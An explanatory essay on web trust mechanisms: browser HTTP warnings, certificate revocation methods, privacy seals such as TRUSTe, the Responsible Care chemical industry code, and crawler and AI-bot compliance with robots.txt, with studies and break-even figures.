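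In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon of two sliders, which opens the site's settings. Google said it made the change because nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, and so displayed the padlock, and because only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood what the padlock meant. Chrome kept the "Not secure" label on HTTP pages.

### Asking before an HTTP page opens

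DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) note in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook that label and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. It never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS page, although an attacker can hijack the visit at that moment.

Google therefore planned to make Chrome ask for permission before opening any public site over HTTP, starting in October 2026. Chrome introduced the prompt earlier that year for people who had chosen its Enhanced Protection mode, and on 21 October DeBlasio and colleagues announced that it was on by default for all users. According to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google says that no other browser does this by default.

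According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, Chrome first tries HTTPS. If that fails and the site seems to be available over HTTP, Chrome asks the user whether to continue. A yes lasts 15 days and is renewed at each visit, so a regular visitor may see the question only once. If a link explicitly specifies HTTPS, or the site has HSTS, Chrome shows an error instead of offering HTTP. Private addresses are exempt from the warning because their owners can't easily get certificates and an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

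In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning and fewer than 1% see three or more. The best estimate of how many sites are affected comes from HTTP Archive's crawl, in which 2.7% of mobile home pages were still on HTTP in 2025. The true share could be lower, because some of those sites may also work over HTTPS, or higher, because an HTTPS site triggers the warning if visitors reach it through an HTTP redirect. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits and found that, for many of them, switching to HTTPS was not especially hard but had not received attention.

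In 2017, when about half of all page loads used HTTP, the same question would have appeared too often to tolerate, and it would have been much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose an attacker blocks HTTPS on one first visit in 10,000. If 40% of sites lack HTTPS, about one question in 4,000 comes from an attack. If 2% lack it, about one in 200 does, and people see far fewer questions overall. A default warning about unverified tool servers, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest for MCP, would at first be closer to the 40% case, appearing often and rarely indicating an attack.

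Even at one in 200, most people who click "continue" will be right to do so, and those under attack see the same question as everyone else. Van Diepen and colleagues object to leaving this decision to users. They propose making HSTS the default for every site, so that the few sites that need HTTP would have to declare it. A site's owner could declare this through a DNS record signed with DNSSEC, which an attacker can't forge, or through a list built into the browser. For all other public sites, the browser would refuse HTTP without asking the user.

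This shifts the work from sites that want HTTPS to sites that want to stay on HTTP. DNSSEC is rare, but only sites that stay on HTTP and use the DNS record would need it, and only 2.4% of web visits depend on HTTP. In tests with a modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, the scheme blocked every downgrade attempt. Checking a record took at most 134 milliseconds, and the browser did so only before opening an unprotected connection.

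However, a site owner who never heard of the change would lose all visitors. Van Diepen and colleagues therefore suggest a transition period in which volunteers' browsers would report sites that still needed a declaration and a central body would contact their owners.

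## Certificate revocation: what browsers do when a safety check gets no answer

A thief who copies the secret key from a bank's server can pose as the bank for as long as browsers accept the matching certificate, which in 2025 could be up to 398 days. The bank can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, which means declaring that nobody should trust it any more. But revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, so browsers have to learn of it some other way.

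### Lists and live queries

The older method is a certificate revocation list, in which an authority publishes the serial numbers of the unexpired certificates it has revoked. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) shows a 1,562-entry list from Let's Encrypt that a browser could keep using for nine days. A browser has to download the whole list to check a single certificate, and the lists of all the authorities that Firefox trusts total about 300 MB, according to Mozilla's article *CRLite* (August 2025). Browsers therefore rarely used these lists.

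The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a question about one certificate:

1. The browser receives the site's certificate, which contains the address of the authority's status server.
2. It sends that server the certificate's serial number.
3. The server returns a signed answer: good, revoked or unknown. The browser can reuse the answer until it expires, often a week later.

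The query delays the page and reveals to the authority which site the person is visiting. Sometimes it gets no answer. A hotel's wireless network, for example, may block everything except its own login page until the guest logs in. If that page uses HTTPS, the browser can't reach the authority to check the page's certificate, so a browser that required an answer would never let the guest log in. The authority's server can also break down, and requiring an answer would then make its customers' sites unreachable. Browsers therefore failed open, loading the page when the query got no answer.

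### Langley's argument

In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*, a 2012 post on his blog ImperialViolet, Chrome engineer Adam Langley explained why this made the check useless, comparing it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use the bank's stolen key, the thief has to intercept the connection between a customer and the bank. A thief who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too. The browser gets no answer, treats this as an ordinary outage and opens the false page.

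Ralph Holz objected on a mailing list that OCSP still works unless the attacker can suppress the victim's traffic at the gateway. Langley (2012) replied in *State of SSL-brokenness* that it is hard to imagine an attacker who could intercept the web traffic but not the OCSP query, because the victim's internet provider carries both. Even if the two later take different routes, a large network can divert the query with a false BGP announcement. The check can work against an attacker close to a bank's server, who doesn't see the customers' queries, but Langley pointed out that such an attacker can obtain new certificates from many authorities.

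The benefit was therefore small, while a successful query took about 0.3 seconds at the median and nearly a second on average. In 2012 Chrome stopped making these queries for most certificates, and Google began sending browsers a short list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, through Chrome's update system. An attacker can also block updates, but has to keep doing so from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during the attack.

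Chrome's list of revoked certificates, the CRLSet, has always been incomplete. In *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley estimated that a full list would grow to about 300 MB within five years. He had hoped that certificate authorities would mark the revocations that mattered, but most did not. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) reports that in October 2024 the CRLSet contained 28,669 of about 8.7 million revoked certificates. This 0.3% is more significant than it looks, because authorities had attributed only about that many revocations to a compromised key. However, Mozilla notes that roughly half of all revocations have no stated reason, and some of those probably involve stolen keys too.

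### What failing closed would have cost

The software company GRC argued for the opposite policy. Firefox had an optional setting that refused any certificate whose OCSP query failed, and GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reports no problems from using the setting since it first appeared.

About 15% of revocation queries timed out, according to Mozilla's *Improving Revocation* (2015). In January 2020 the figure was still over 7% among people testing the Beta version of Firefox (Mozilla's *Introducing CRLite* (2020)). Among users of Nightly, an earlier-stage test version, it was 9.9% that winter, and each timeout made the user wait a full second without getting any revocation data (Mozilla's *CRLite* (2020)). Some of the missing answers would have arrived if the browser had waited longer.

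Firefox often had a recent answer already, so it did not always need a live query. Schanck found that without the newer system described below, 17% of revocation checks required a live query. If 10% of those queries had timed out and Firefox had failed closed, it would have refused about 1.7% of the certificates it checked, or one in 60. Nearly all of those refusals would have been false alarms. This estimate is rough because the 17% and 10% figures come from different years.

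Status checks can also fail for many sites at once. Chung, Lok and colleagues, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, queried 536 status servers every hour from six places around the world between April and September 2018. More than a third of the servers had at least one outage. During one two-hour outage, clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul could not check the certificates of about 163,000 popular sites. If browsers had failed closed, anyone able to overload a status server could have caused the same disruption on purpose.

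No browser maker wanted to be the first to show errors when a revocation check got no answer. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* reports that a speaker at a 2012 panel described the fear that users who started seeing errors would switch to a less strict browser.

### Must-Staple: a site asks to be refused

OCSP Must-Staple, a standard from 2015, let a site's owner ask browsers to fail closed for that site alone, much as HSTS does for encryption. It built on stapling, in which the website fetches the authority's signed answer and sends it with the certificate. The browser then doesn't have to contact the authority, so there is no delay and no loss of privacy. But stapling alone doesn't stop a thief, who can leave the answer out.

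Must-Staple puts an instruction in the certificate to refuse it if no valid answer comes with it. The thief can't remove the instruction without invalidating the authority's signature. After the bank revokes the certificate, the thief can at most keep attaching the last good answer until it expires, typically within a week.

In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found the instruction in only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or less than 0.03%. Among the million most popular sites, they found 100 such certificates.

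They also tested whether browsers enforced the requirement. All the major browsers requested a stapled answer, but only Firefox, on desktop and Android, rejected the certificate when the answer was missing. The others opened the page without sending their own query.

The two web server programs they tested, Apache and Nginx, had faults that could lock out honest visitors:

| What the server should do | Apache | Nginx |
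|---|---|---|
| Fetch an answer before the first visitor arrives | No, the visitor has to wait | No, the visitor gets no answer |
| Stop using an answer once it expires | No | Yes |
| Keep a valid answer when the authority's server fails | No | Yes |

The last fault matters most, because Apache threw away a valid answer and so turned a short outage at the authority into an outage of the site. An answer is typically valid for a week, so a site that kept its answer could get through an outage of a few hours. Chung and colleagues therefore did not regard the authorities' outages as a barrier to Must-Staple.

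Must-Staple was a poor trade-off for site owners because it protected only visitors who used Firefox and could also lock those visitors out. Support from Chrome would have changed that trade-off, but in *Feature request*, a discussion on a Chromium mailing list, a developer said that Google's measurements showed the feature was not ready. Another participant asked whether those measurements were public.

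Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of the certificates that carried the instruction, and it stopped issuing them in May 2025. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) attributes the decision to the lack of browser support and the risk of downtime from popular server software.

### Sending the answer in advance

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. The main reason for the shutdown was privacy, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025), because a certificate authority could come under legal pressure to record who visits which site. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only through revocation lists. Google's certificate authority set 1 May 2026 as the date for dropping OCSP (Google, *October 2025*, 2025).

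The lists became practical because Mozilla found a way to compress them. Its system, CRLite, uses public logs that record nearly every certificate. Mozilla's servers first build a small filter that matches every revoked certificate but also, by accident, some valid ones. Because the logs include the valid certificates too, the servers can find these accidental matches and build a second filter to separate them from the revoked ones. Together, the two filters give the right result for every certificate they cover. On 31 October 2024 they covered 903 million certificates in 7 MB, less than one byte for each revoked certificate.

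Firefox has used CRLite for all desktop users since version 137, released in 2025. The browser updates its copy of the revocation data every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day on average. An attacker in a café can't block this check, because the browser already has the data. Pages also load faster. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds.

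Schanck found that CRLite handled about 93% of checks among Firefox Nightly users. Another 5% involved certificates outside the downloaded data, probably new ones and those from private authorities, and the remaining 2% came from users who had not downloaded any data. Since version 142, Firefox no longer sends OCSP queries for ordinary certificates, which prove only control of a domain, so it generally has to accept those that CRLite doesn't cover without checking for revocation.

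Geoff Huston, who wrote the article on APNIC's blog, tested the whole system in April 2026. He obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it a few hours later and waited 48 hours. Firefox, Chrome and Safari still accepted it. A single test can't show why, though the certificate's age may partly explain Firefox's result.

### Certificates that last days

Langley had suggested a simpler solution in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). An authority could issue certificates that are valid for only a few days and renew them automatically. To revoke a certificate, the authority would stop renewing it.

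If certificates expire quickly, a browser can fail closed without a live query by comparing the expiry date with its clock, as it already does for every certificate. The thief gains nothing by blocking messages, because once the certificate expires, the thief would need the authority to sign a new one. If the authority is down for six hours, an honest site with two days left on its certificate can try again later without its visitors noticing. Under OCSP, the answer had to arrive while the visitor was waiting.

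In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and no browser learns of the revocation, the certificate remains usable for another 3.3 days on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day certificate. The short certificates are optional, and a site whose renewal fails for a week would go offline. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) says there is no plan to make them the default, because not every site has fully automated its renewals.

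Most sites still use longer-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says that the vast majority of those it issues last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will lower its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes limit how long a stolen key remains useful, but Huston doubts that they will help much, since attackers often need only hours.

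### When to refuse on silence

Whether a receiver should refuse when a check gets no answer depends partly on how often honest parties fail the check and whether an attacker can cause the silence. Suppose one connection in 100,000 comes from an attacker with a revoked certificate. If 1.7% of honest checks get no answer, as estimated for Firefox, a browser that fails closed turns away about 1,700 honest sites to stop one attack. Refusal then pays only if the attack would do more harm than losing 1,700 pages. The table gives this break-even harm for other failure rates:

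| Honest checks that get no answer | If the attacker can block the check | If the attacker cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 lost pages | 100,000 lost pages |
| 1.7% | 1,700 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100,000 |

If an attacker can't block the revocation check, it goes unanswered no more often for an attacker than for an honest site. A missing answer is then no evidence of an attack, and it is reasonable for the browser to fail open, meaning it connects anyway, because the check still catches most attackers. If the attacker can block the check, failing open lets every competent attacker through. The browser then has to refuse the connection when no answer comes, get the answer in advance, or accept that the check gives little protection.

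The harm from accepting a revoked certificate depends on the site. Losing one's savings to a fake bank may well be worse than having 1,700 pages fail to load, but reading a forged recipe is not. No single default suits both kinds of site, so it made sense to let each site choose, as Must-Staple did, even though Must-Staple failed in practice.

Letting users override the refusal makes false alarms less disruptive but lets some attacks succeed. Suppose seeing a warning is a tenth as bad for a user as losing the page, and half of the users under attack heed it. At a failure rate of 1.7%, the break-even harm falls from 1,700 lost pages to 340. But if frequent false alarms lead users to click through, and only 5% of those under attack heed the warning, the break-even harm rises to 3,400. An override is therefore most useful when honest parties rarely fail the check.

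An AI agent working unattended has nobody to ask when it can't find out whether a tool's certificate is still valid. It can often try again later or use another tool, so refusing to use the first one may only delay the task. Refusing does more harm when the task can't wait, and the agent's operator has to decide beforehand which actions it may take when the check gets no answer.

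## Privacy seals and industry codes: when the less trustworthy join

A privacy seal, unlike an HTTPS certificate or a DMARC record, is a claim about how its owner treats people. From the late 1990s, organisations such as TRUSTe let websites display a seal, typically on a registration or checkout page, to show that they handled personal data properly. To get TRUSTe's seal, a site vouched for its own practices, disclosed what data it collected and how it used that data, accepted a complaints procedure and paid up to $7,999 a year. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

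### Half a million sites

Edelman tested whether sites with TRUSTe's seal were safer than others. He compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, for about half a million of the most visited sites, as ranked by a large US internet provider. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer, scanned for spyware, and checked for excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

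| | With TRUSTe's seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Untrustworthy share | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so visitors had reason to trust a site slightly less if it displayed the seal. Even so, about 95 in 100 sites with the seal were trustworthy. Visitors could learn almost nothing from a missing seal, because very few sites had one.

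Popular or commercial sites might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail the tests, so Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com, .org or something else. Even with both controls, his estimate implies that if a site without the seal had a 2.5% chance of being untrustworthy, a comparable site with the seal had a chance of about 4.6%.

Complexity matters more, because a site without forms or downloads can't send spam to people who sign up or give them spyware, and TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the difference shrank but remained statistically significant, so complexity explains part of the original gap. His coefficients correspond to a rise in risk from about 4.7% to 6.9%, which is one and a half times the risk rather than twice.

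SiteAdvisor also measured conduct that TRUSTe did not certify. TRUSTe's rules for websites did not limit how many emails a member could send or what software it could offer. One member, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could do this without breaking the policy. Edelman argues, probably rightly, that users read a seal as a general sign of good conduct. His figures show that the seal was a poor guide to what users cared about, but not that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

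Edelman also found TRUSTe's old member lists in the Internet Archive. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures cover TRUSTe's whole member list, while the 5.4% in the main comparison covers only 924 popular members. The zero in 1998 is weak evidence that the membership got worse, because 28 sites drawn from a population with a 3.4% rate would include no untrustworthy site 38% of the time. The rise from 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 is better evidence. But Edelman had to judge earlier members by their recent behaviour. A site that behaved badly in 2000 and later reformed would count as trustworthy, which makes the early years look better than they were.

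### A stricter seal with few members

BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, ran a competing privacy seal. An applicant had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet three dozen rules about its privacy policy and practices. Of the 287 popular sites with this seal, 3 (1.0%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

This advantage was not statistically significant. At the ordinary rate, about 7 of the 287 member sites would be untrustworthy. Only 3 were, but chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 7% of the time. For complex sites, meaning those with a form or a download, Edelman's table gives the seal a negative effect, also not significant, although his text says the advantage holds for them. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because with only 3 untrustworthy members in total, an effect that large would mean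 that only about 30 of the 287 sites were complex.

The careful review also kept the privacy seal rare. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part. BBBOnLine's reliability seal had about fifty thousand members. It reviewed them less closely, and they were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal holders.

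### How a poor seal survives

If visitors knew that sites with TRUSTe's seal were slightly less trustworthy, no site would pay for it. Yet hundreds of firms renewed it every year, and a firm can easily test whether a seal is profitable by showing it to only some of its visitors. In a 2006 draft, Edelman sketched two models of how such a seal could last.

In the first, users learn slowly. A certifier starts with a high minimum quality, Q1, and then lowers it to Q2. Each period, users give a weight ρ to what they believed before and 1 − ρ to the quality they now observe. In period t they believe the minimum to be:

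ρ^(t−1) Q1 + (1 − ρ^(t−1)) Q2

Users trust the seal until their estimate of its standard falls below the level they demand. Suppose sites' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and users demand at least 0.5. The certifier first requires 0.8, then lowers its standard to 0.2, which lets it sell the seal to 80% of sites. If it kept to the 0.5 that users demand, it could sell to only 50%. If ρ, the weight users give their previous estimate, is 0.8, they trust the lower standard for three periods. If ρ is 0.95, they trust it for thirteen. If each period is a year, cheating is profitable in the first case only if the certifier discounts future income by more than about 28% a year. In the second case, a discount of about 7% is enough.

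Slow learning explains why standards fall. It doesn't explain why sites with a seal would be worse than those without one, because any minimum above zero still excludes the worst. For that, some good sites must decide not to apply. In the second model, some users are naive and always believe the seal. A site buys it if

n × π × p × r > c

where n is its yearly number of visitors, π its profit on a sale, p the share of naive visitors, r the increase in their chance of buying, and c the yearly cost of the seal. A site with 100,000 visitors, a profit of $10 a sale, 10% naive visitors and an increase of one percentage point earns an extra $1,000 a year from the seal. A well-known site gains less because visitors already trust it, while an obscure one gains more. This can produce adverse selection if the obscure sites are also the worse ones. Some famous companies, such as Microsoft and eBay,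 carried the seal anyway. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's founding companies had a different motive, since they preferred private certification to regulation by the FTC.

Certifiers also have a financial reason not to be strict. Edelman (2006) points out on his website that they earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own reports none of them required a member to change anything. Edelman rejects the explanation that revocations were rare because bad sites were afraid to apply, since TRUSTe had a small staff and outsiders had uncovered the known violations.

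### TRUSTe's reply and the FTC's case

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study on its blog, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful tool but no authority on privacy, and said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme errs towards calling them trustworthy.

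TRUSTe also disputed the four examples Edelman named. Two, including Maxmoolah, had left the programme. A third had never had the seal and was listed as a member because of a database error. The fourth was still a member and would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe under the post, wrote that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out.

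These corrections hardly change the result. Without all four sites, 46 of 920 members (5.0%) would still be untrustworthy. The members' rate would fall to 2.5% only if SiteAdvisor had misjudged 27 of the 50 and made no such mistakes about other sites. The rejection rate does not settle the matter either, because it does not show how many bad sites were among the 88% that TRUSTe accepted.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the for-profit company that supplied his data, which gave him an interest in people taking its ratings seriously. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he replies that the company's methodology can be judged on its own merits. The tests he describes did not depend on whether a site had a seal, but SiteAdvisor decided what counted as untrustworthy.

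In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified every member each year, but according to the complaint it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let members keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The following March the FTC (2015) finalized the order, which required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting its certification process. Fox Business' *FTC says firm that offered online privacy certificates didn't check compliance* reports that TRUSTe said it regretted not living up to its own standards. The case supports Edelman's view that TRUSTe checked its members too little, though the FTC did not allege that the unchecked members were worse than other sites.

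A privacy seal is an image that stays on a web page until someone removes it, whereas a web certificate expires automatically.

### Joining and changing

Edelman's 5.4% could have come about in two ways. Bad sites may have been likelier to join, which is adverse selection. Or ordinary sites may have joined and then behaved worse because the seal protected them from suspicion, which economists call moral hazard. A single measurement can't separate the two. The table shows invented emissions for the members of an industry code and for other firms, before and after the members joined:

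| | Dirtier firms join | Members slacken after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Members before | 120 | 100 |
| Others before | 100 | 100 |
| Members after | 108 | 108 |
| Others after | 90 | 90 |

If firms are measured only after they join, members are 20% dirtier in both cases. A receiver choosing a partner today can therefore treat the cases alike, but whoever runs the scheme needs a different remedy for each. Screening applicants helps if dirtier firms are more likely to join, while checks after admission help if firms slacken once they are members. Forcing every firm to join would end the selection but could spread the slackening to the whole industry.

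### Who joined Responsible Care

The two effects are easier to separate in the chemical industry, because US factories have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned public opinion against the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each firm assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which had expelled nobody for falling short.

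In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

In 1990, members were more often large, well-known companies that focused on chemicals. King and Lenox also found that members operated in more polluting branches of the industry and emitted more than comparable plants in the same branch. The industry's bad reputation threatened well-known companies the most, while dirtier firms could benefit most from appearing responsible.

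The 1990 figures are weaker evidence of selection than they seem, because many of these firms must have joined the association before it had a code. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 did choose the code, and they too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out. King and Lenox also consider the possibility that members only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

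### Whether members slackened

The evidence on behaviour after joining is more mixed. From 1990 on, members improved more slowly relative to their branch than non-members did. When King and Lenox added a separate baseline for every firm, to allow for lasting differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That estimate depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

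King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. The average non-member's yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, and the average member's by only about 2. This difference was still significant when each firm had its own baseline. Members' reductions did not slow down, so the difference doesn't prove that they slackened. They suggest that the code may have drawn attention to non-members, which then had to improve.

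Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, object that the first comparison does not correct for who chose to join, which could bias the result in either direction. The code would look worse if firms that find pollution hard to cut joined to learn from others, and better if firms joined that were going to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that King and Lenox relied on production figures that factories reported inconsistently, so that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

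Their own method relies on companies joining as a whole. If local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes the company more likely to join, then a Dow plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons that have nothing to do with its own pollution. Comparing such plants with non-members should show the effect of membership itself. In a working paper on the years 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction on average, and increases of 7 to 9% in some versions of the analysis. In the version published in 2013, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average.

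That would be evidence of moral hazard, but the result depends on the method. In the working paper's raw averages, pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at others. The method also assumes that what an owner learns at one plant does not make its other plants cleaner. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but the size of their estimate changed considerably between versions of the paper. The evidence that membership did not reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

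Accidents may be different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety improved. This may be because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, a code without penalties works best where members would benefit from following it anyway.

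### What outside audits changed

The association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded to such criticism by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it pointed to a modernised management system and a security programme with mandatory outside verification. Outside certification of the whole management system became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013).

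In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the emissions of members and non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the audits had no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants either. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but the audits clearly did not transform the programme. King is more positive, and in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* he says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise.

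The auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, and a firm can have such a system without emitting less. This may partly explain the result, but it can't fully explain it. The association modelled its audits on those for ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also certifies systems rather than emissions. Yet Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut their pollution more than others did.

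King and Lenox suggested that a code needs penalties from informed outsiders. Their example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. It twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

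## Web crawlers and browsing agents: who says what they are

Many of the programs that visit websites are crawlers, which collect pages for search engines or for training AI models. Others are browsing agents, which read pages and press buttons for a particular person. Either kind can hide that it is a program. Site owners often want to admit some of these programs and refuse others, but the standard method works only on programs that identify themselves.

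### A request that crawlers may ignore

Since 1994 site owners have been able to state their wishes in a file called robots.txt. This example asks GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay away from the whole site, and all other crawlers to stay out of one folder:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

A well-behaved crawler reads a site's robots.txt file before it visits any page. It follows the rules listed under its own name or, if its name is missing, those under the asterisk. It also sends its name, called the user agent, with every request. The IETF standardized the format as RFC 9309 in 2022. Under that standard, the rules are a request and do not control access. A crawler can ignore them, use another crawler's name or pose as an ordinary browser.

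RFC 9309 also covers cases where a crawler can't get a site's robots.txt. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may visit everything, which is a fail-open default. If a server error makes the file unavailable, the crawler must assume that everything is forbidden. Crawlers apply both defaults to themselves, so the defaults restrain only crawlers that are already willing to obey.

AI has made website owners much stricter about crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), between April 2023 and April 2024 the share of text covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in large training collections, and to over a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites. Owners have a commercial motive, because AI systems can answer questions without sending anyone to the site. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result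 in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not, though Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

Site owners disagree, however, about whether to allow AI crawlers. GPTBot is the AI crawler they most often ban by name and also the one they most often allow by name. Most owners don't distinguish between crawlers. In the sample for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1% of robots.txt files contained only rules that applied to all crawlers.

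### Which bots obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured how often bots obeyed robots.txt on their university's websites. They logged about 3.9 million requests to 36 sites over 40 days. On one busy site, they also replaced the usual mild robots.txt with three increasingly strict versions, changing the file every two weeks. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second allowed them into only one section, and the third banned them from every page. Eight crawlers, including Google's, were exempt from the last two. The table shows how often the main kinds of bot complied. Under the full ban, a bot counted as complying if it fetched nothing except robots.txt.

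| Kind of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which fetch pages to answer a user | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers, which collect training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| SEO crawlers, which study how sites rank in searches | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers, which run without a window | 4% | 28% | 1% |
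| Average of all kinds | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The averages fit this, but the first column overstates the bots' obedience, because many of them already left 30 seconds between pages before they were asked to. AI assistants and data scrapers also obeyed the full ban better than the partial one. GPTBot's compliance, for instance, rose from 31% under the partial ban to 100% under the full one.

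The 19% average for search engines is hard to interpret. Four of the five search crawlers with individual results complied with the ban at least 93% of the time, and the fifth, Yandex's, was exempt. If the average includes exempt crawlers, it counts permitted visits as violations.

Compliance varied widely among AI bots. Under the full ban, OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot complied fully. Perplexity's declared crawler complied 20% of the time, ByteDance's 3% and Apple's 4%, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. Impostors may account for some of the violations, since Kim and colleagues found signs that other bots were using the names of well-known ones.

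A public promise to obey helps predict whether a bot will comply. Of the 18 bots in the individual results whose operators make this promise, 11 complied with the full ban more than 90% of the time. None of the 10 bots whose operators make no such promise or have no known policy complied more than 38% of the time. Three of the seven bots that broke the promise, Iframely and two Microsoft bots, fetch previews of shared links, which their operators may not regard as crawling.

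During the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for them. On other sites with restrictions, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file again within a week, so stricter rules may take a long time to have an effect.

The results cover only bots with recognised names, which made 42% of the visits in the logs. The other visits came from people and from bots that hid their identity or gave an unfamiliar name, and nobody could reliably tell those bots from people. The results therefore leave out the bots that site owners worry about most, and compliance among all bots is probably lower than the table suggests.

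### The penalty for giving a name

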